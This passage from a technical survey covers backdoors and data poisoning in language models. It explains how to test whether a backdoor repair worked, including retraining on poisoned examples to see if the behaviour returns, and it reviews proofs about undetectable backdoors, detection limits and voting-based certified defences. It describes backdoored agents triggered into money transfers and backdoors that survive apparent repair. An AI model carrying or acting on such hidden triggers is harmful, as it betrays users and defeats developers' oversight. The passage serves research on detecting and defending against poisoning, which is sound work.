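Researchers could test this on Wang and Murfet's small language model by continuing to train a finished copy with normal, zero and negative weights, and tracking the induction heads. They would also need to record the loss on ordinary text, because a general decline in ability could look like a successful repair.

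### Checking behaviour and internal measurements

After any of these remedies, the developer should first test the model with and without the trigger, on prompts not used in the repair. A dozen prompts are too few, just as 13 clean models were too few in the test of Microsoft's scanner. An attack that failed on all twelve prompts could still have a true success rate of 22%. The untriggered prompts should include harmful requests as well as ordinary tasks, since a repair can make the model worse at refusing.

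The developer should then repeat the internal measurement that first indicated a problem, and take at least one other measurement that the repair didn't use. Kim and colleagues' edit sets bᵀW′ to zero by design, so measuring what the edited matrices write along b would show success even if the backdoor also worked another way. If a circuit has several similar heads, the developer should test what the heads can do together, because weaker heads can take over from a disabled one.

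Traces of an implanted mechanism may remain after the behaviour has stopped. In one of Huang and colleagues' repaired agents, the original trigger no longer caused a money transfer, but the middle layers still showed signs that the agent recognised it. Huang and colleagues could also train agents to report that they had seen a trigger and then refuse to act on it. An agent can therefore recognise a trigger without obeying it, so a remaining trace is a reason for further testing but doesn't prove that the repair failed.

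The next tests should use inputs unlike those used in the repair, such as altered triggers, other languages and longer conversations. In Fu and Gao's smallest model, the backdoor worked on every test prompt with its exact trigger and on 60% of prompts with a range of other endings. For a mechanism without a trigger, these tests need inputs for which the wanted and unwanted mechanisms produce different outputs.

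### Trying to bring the behaviour back

The last test is to retrain the repaired model briefly on a few examples of the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour returns much faster than a clean model would learn it, the repair probably hid the mechanism and left much of it in place.

Fu and Gao ran this test with the necessary controls, mainly on a 500-million-parameter model. They trained each repaired model on five poisoned examples and measured the attack's success on 12 new prompts after each pass. Before this retraining, the attack's success rate was 0% on every model in the table.

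| Starting model | After one pass | After two passes | Loss in the first pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, with one direction removed from each module | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Backdoored, with six directions removed from both adapter matrices | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Same, plus directions copied from a clean adapter | 0% | 25% | 2.65 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Base model with a clean adapter | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

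The edit in the first row seemed to have removed the backdoor completely until the retraining. It had removed the strongest part of the adapter's response to the trigger, but 58% of the response remained, spread over other directions. When the researchers removed more of the response, the backdoor returned more slowly. With 28% left, the backdoor's success rate after one pass of retraining was 75%, and with 12% left it was zero. Pruning and several other published edits also failed the test, with the backdoor succeeding 92% to 100% of the time after one pass.

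These results would be easy to misread without the clean base model for comparison. The clean model had also learned the backdoor by the second pass, so a developer who looked only then could not have told a hidden backdoor from none. The test therefore has to be short, and the developer should record the loss as well as the success rate, because a head start can show up in the loss before the behaviour appears.

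Relearning a backdoor slowly doesn't prove it was removed either. The model with a clean adapter had never contained the backdoor, yet it learned the attack more slowly than the base model. Clean training can therefore slow the learning of an attack, which might hide an incomplete repair. The 25% in the third row also makes that repair look better than it is. On a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds, the repair scored 43% and the clean adapter 42%.

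Other researchers have found the same rapid return. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), models repaired by pruning regained high attack success after as few as 50 poisoned examples, while models repaired by the paper's own weight edit regained it much more slowly.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested relearning on models that had unlearned dangerous knowledge, though not on their backdoored ones. They trained repeatedly on just two examples and calculated how much of the lost knowledge returned:

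share restored = (score after relearning − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

One model originally answered 62.5% of biology questions correctly. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered this to 37.4%, and relearning from two examples raised it back to 63.0%. With latent adversarial training added, unlearning lowered the score to 26.9%, close to guessing, and relearning raised it to 55.4%, which restored 80% of the lost accuracy. Across all methods and subjects, relearning restored an average of 75% of the lost accuracy without latent adversarial training and 60% with it. Two examples can't teach a model a whole subject, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning.

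A developer could adapt the test to a mechanism without a trigger. For the bracket task, the developer would repair a counting network until it rejected strings like ))((, then train it briefly on a few such strings labelled "valid". For comparison, they would give the same training to a network that had always checked nesting. If the repaired network started accepting new strings of this kind much sooner than the comparison network, the counting rule was probably still there.

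## What can be proved about poisoning and detection

A model can pass every available test and still contain a backdoor. Proofs can sometimes settle questions that testing leaves open. Some show that no practical detector can find certain backdoors, and others guarantee that a limited amount of poison can't change a particular answer. Nearly all of these proofs concern a model's outputs, and many assume an attacker with far more control than someone who adds documents to a corpus.

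### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company get any application approved by changing it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested.

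In the first construction, the bank can query the model but can't read its weights. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the clean and backdoored models differ. The construction works for any model, though someone who reads the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

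In the second, the bank sees all the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but gives the algorithm's random starting numbers a hidden structure. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if certain mathematical problems are hard, no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting model from one trained honestly. For one type of network, the proof assumes that some problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as much of modern cryptography does. For another, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can find a large group of points, all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph. Both types of network are shallow and use randomly generated features, so they are very different from language models.

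Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to deep networks and to detectors with unlimited computing power. Their backdoor is a list of numbers, z, that the company can add to any input with very little effect on the output. Two quite different images can then look almost identical to the model. The attacker changes only how the first layer's random weights are generated. The distributions of honest and backdoored models differ by at most about

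ε ≈ √(m/n)

where the first layer turns n numbers into m, and the formula leaves out constants and logarithms. A detector that sees one model, with even odds of a backdoor, is right with probability at most ½ + ε/2. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, that is roughly 55%.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help with detection because honest models also have lists like z, though nobody can find them efficiently. Finding one by exhaustive search therefore wouldn't show that anyone had planted it. The proof requires a random first layer that training never changes, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition because training changes their first layer.

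A client can block the attacks on randomness by supplying the random numbers and checking that the company used them. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this is much harder when the company also provides the expertise and chooses how to train the model.

An attacker who can only add documents doesn't control the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors from poisoned data are detectable, and cite spectral signatures as evidence. That evidence is weak, because spectral signatures flagged many clean images in Li and colleagues' test.

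### No universal detector

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves an impossibility result that applies to poisoned data. In its setup, an attacker replaces a share γ of the training examples, and the detector has the whole training set and an exact description of clean data. If there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than guessing on some combination of clean data and poison.

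If there are only K possible examples, a detector with an error rate of α needs a training set of at least about

N ≈ √( βK log(1/2α) )

where β limits how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, the minimum for images like those in CIFAR-10 is 10³⁶⁹⁷. Even for strings of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, the formula gives about 10²².

These numbers are less discouraging than they look, because the theorem covers every possible kind of clean data, including kinds unlike any real text. A detector designed for a particular attack can still work.

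Pichler and colleagues also proved that detection is possible when K is small. A defender could make it small by sorting documents into a few kinds and counting them. It is then enough to have

N > K² log(2K/α) / [ 2γ²(1 − β)² ]

Suppose there are ten kinds of document, 1% of the documents are poisoned, and the poison's mixture of kinds differs from the clean mixture by at least half (β = 0.5). For an error rate of 10%, the defender needs about 10.6 million documents, fewer than a large corpus contains. This test could catch a mechanism attack that works by changing the mixture of data. But the defender has to know the clean proportions exactly, and an attacker who knows the ten kinds can write poison that matches those proportions.

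### Recognising a trigger in use

A defender might instead wait for someone to use the backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker chooses an ordinary function and a distribution of inputs. A trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution, and the attacker alters the function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger, changing at most a fraction ε of all answers. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

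With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of being right is about

1 − c · VC · ε

or one half if that is larger. Here c is a constant, and VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions of this type can label in every possible way. The defender trains new models on small samples of the suspect function's own answers and lets them vote on the input in question. If the backdoor affects few inputs, most samples miss it and most votes give the original answer. Rare triggers are therefore easier to catch in this game. But VC can run into the billions for a large neural network, and the guarantee then covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

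With realistic limits on computing time, defence is possible for any type of function that a computer can learn efficiently. Defence is impossible for computer programs in general if certain cryptographic tools exist, including a way to scramble a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The impossibility result assumes an attacker who writes the function directly and doesn't have to produce it by training.

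Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence that examines how a function computes its answer. In a decision tree, a backdoor that affects very few inputs must lie at the end of a long branch, so the defender can check the length of the branch that an input follows, which takes no longer than running the tree once. They show with a counterexample that the equivalent check for logical formulas, looking for parts that receive unusual inputs, can fail. In one backdoored formula, the backdoor changes the answer to only one input, yet every part receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time. A defender who looks for rarely used components in a neural network might be misled in the same way.

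The game doesn't cover the bracket attack. The game's trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, but strings like ))(( never appear in the training data.

### What poisoned labels can hide

An attacker who can only poison data can't plant a signature check like the one in the loan example. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proved this for attacks in which the attacker's secret rule affects only the training labels.

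Suppose an attacker labels m examples using a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, then trains a model on them. If the attack works, the model responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs, so it has learned the rule from m examples. A defender with m examples labelled the same way can run the same training and learn the rule too. An attacker therefore cannot feasibly plant a rule that is infeasible to learn, such as one that checks signatures.

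Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the complex rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided the sum by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The table shows accuracy on new lists after training with 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50%.

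| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Complex | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the complex rule, the attacker's models scored 82–87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised many of those examples without learning the rule.

Kaneko's theorem helps only a defender who already has enough labelled examples of the trigger, which are often the hardest thing to get. It covers working out the rule, but not detecting that a backdoor exists or defending against attackers who optimise the inputs themselves. The bracket attack relied entirely on the choice of strings, so the theorem gives no assurance about mechanism attacks of that kind.

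As Khilar notes, the proofs of undetectability assume an attacker who constructs the weights. The table compares these results.

| Result | What the attacker controls | What is impossible | Applies to a data-only attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, queries only | The finished model | Efficiently finding an input that exposes the backdoor | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, full access | Random numbers used in training | Efficiently telling the model from a clean one | No |
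| Bogdanov and colleagues | Random numbers in the first layer | Reliably telling the model from a clean one, with any amount of computing | No |
| Christiano and colleagues, general programs | The function itself | Efficiently recognising the trigger | No |
| Pichler and colleagues | A share of the training data | Building one detector for all data and all poison | Yes |
| Kaneko | Labels of the poisoned data | Planting a rule that a defender with enough examples can't learn | Yes, if only the labels depend on the rule |

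### Guarantees from voting

A defender can sometimes guarantee that poisoning won't change a prediction, even without detecting the poison. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each and use the models' most common prediction. A fixed formula assigns each sample to a part using only the sample's own content, so an added sample can affect only one model.

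Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380 for answer A over answer B. In the worst case, every poisoned sample lands in a different part and switches one vote from A to B. With 119 poisoned samples, A still wins by 501 to 499. With 120, the vote is tied at 500 each, and the result depends on the rule for ties. With 121, B can win. In general, the answer is safe against r added samples if

n_A − n_B > 2r

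where n_A and n_B are the votes for the two leading answers. Changing an existing sample counts as two changes, because it removes the sample from one part and may add the new version to another. The same vote therefore tolerates only 59 altered samples.

The 250 documents that planted a gibberish backdoor exceed this guarantee, which would cover them only if the vote were at least 751 to 249. The attack could still fail, because the guarantee counts every model that receives any poison as lost. If the formula assigned the documents at random, they would reach about 221 of the 1,000 models, most of which would receive only one, and a single poisoned document may well have no effect.

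*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger wouldn't work on models trained without the poison.

The number of poisoned samples a vote can tolerate depends on the task. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi guaranteed at least half of the test answers against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs that are harder to classify, the same guarantee covered only nine. A model can learn to read digits from a smaller part of the data than it needs to classify photographs. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantees by assigning each sample to several models in a planned way.

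*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs n clean samples to answer a question correctly, a training set of N samples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If this is true, no defence can improve on voting with the most data-efficient models by more than a constant factor.

### Why language models are a poor fit

Language models need so much text that dividing a corpus among many of them means each must be small. Splitting 15 trillion tokens among 1,000 models leaves 15 billion for each, enough for about 750 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Running all 1,000 and combining their outputs would take about as much computation per token as running one model with 750 billion parameters, the size that the undivided corpus could support.

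Guarantees against poisoning are also harder to prove for generated text than for a single label. If poison changes one token, every later token depends on the changed text, so separate guarantees for each token don't guarantee the whole sentence. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, address this problem for poisoning of data used after pretraining. They distinguish guarantees that the output won't change at all from guarantees that a particular harmful output won't appear.

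The second kind can be much stronger. If the attacker in the earlier vote of 620 to 380 wants a harmful token that no model chose, they first have to move 240 votes from A to that token, which leaves A and B with 380 each. Moving another 94, split equally between A and B, gives the harmful token 334 votes against 333 for each of the others. The attack therefore needs 334 poisoned samples, so 250 could change the answer but couldn't produce that token.

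Ghitu and Wicker certified an agent's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of its training data. In tests, voting cut the success rate of real backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models for every token is still slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model sped this up but weakened the guarantees.

### Exact answers for very small models

Voting changes how the model works, and its guarantees allow for attacks that might be impossible in practice. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) calculates the worst possible attack on an ordinary training run. It writes every allowed change to the data, every training step and the final test as one set of equations and constraints. An optimiser then searches for the most damaging attack. If the search finishes, it has found that attack and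 proved that no allowed attack does more damage.

All the experiments used models with a single linear layer and 80 to 320 training samples. In a test with 100 samples, the optimiser could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed fewer than six labels. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion to choose six. When the optimiser ran out of time, it still gave a valid upper limit on the damage, though the true maximum could have been lower. The results also hold only for one random starting point and one data order.

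### A certificate for a mechanism

These guarantees protect an answer, but a defender worried about mechanism attacks would want to protect an internal structure. If φ(D) is an observable of the model trained on data D, such as the strength of its induction heads, the certificate would have the form

|φ(D ∪ P) − φ(D)| ≤ B for every set P of at most k documents

If suppressing the circuit required a change larger than B, the developer would know that no k added documents could do it.

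Susceptibilities don't provide such a limit. They predict the effect of a small shift towards one document or mixture, while a certificate has to cover larger shifts and every document an attacker could write. Susceptibilities also describe an average over nearby weight settings, not the single setting training reaches. Elliott and Murfet's convergence proof concerns how accurate the estimates are, not how large an effect an attacker could have.

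A strict limit on the average itself is possible, however. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues show that a similar probability distribution can't change much when the function at its centre changes only slightly. The same reasoning works for the posterior behind susceptibilities. Suppose the loss of every weight setting on the new data differs from its loss on the old data by at most C. A shift of size h then multiplies each setting's relative probability by a factor between e^(−nβhC) and e^(nβhC). If the observable's highest and lowest values differ by R, it follows that

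|⟨φ⟩_h − ⟨φ⟩| ≤ R tanh(nβhC/2)

In the earlier example with two halves, R is 2, C is 0.2, nβ is 50 and h is 1%. The limit is 0.0999, and the actual change was 0.0997.

This limit is nearly useless for a language model. The product nh is roughly the number of tokens added. With β and C both equal to 1, the limit allows a single added token to move the average by up to 46% of its range, and the 420,000 tokens in 250 poisoned documents to move it across almost all of it. A language model's loss is also unbounded, so C may be infinite unless the developer caps the loss.

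The exact method could in principle certify an observable of the trained model, because Sosnin and colleagues let the attacker's goal be a function of the final weights. But even the small bracket transformers are far larger than any model they tested, and attention uses exponentials, which their quadratic equations can't represent exactly.

A developer could get a simpler guarantee by training 999 models on separate parts of the data, measuring the induction heads in each and taking the median score. If an attacker added 100 documents, at most 100 scores would be affected, so the median without the poison must lie between the 400th and 600th measured scores, even if the developer didn't know which models were poisoned. But the guarantee would cover only the median of many small models, and a single model trained on all the data could still have a different circuit.
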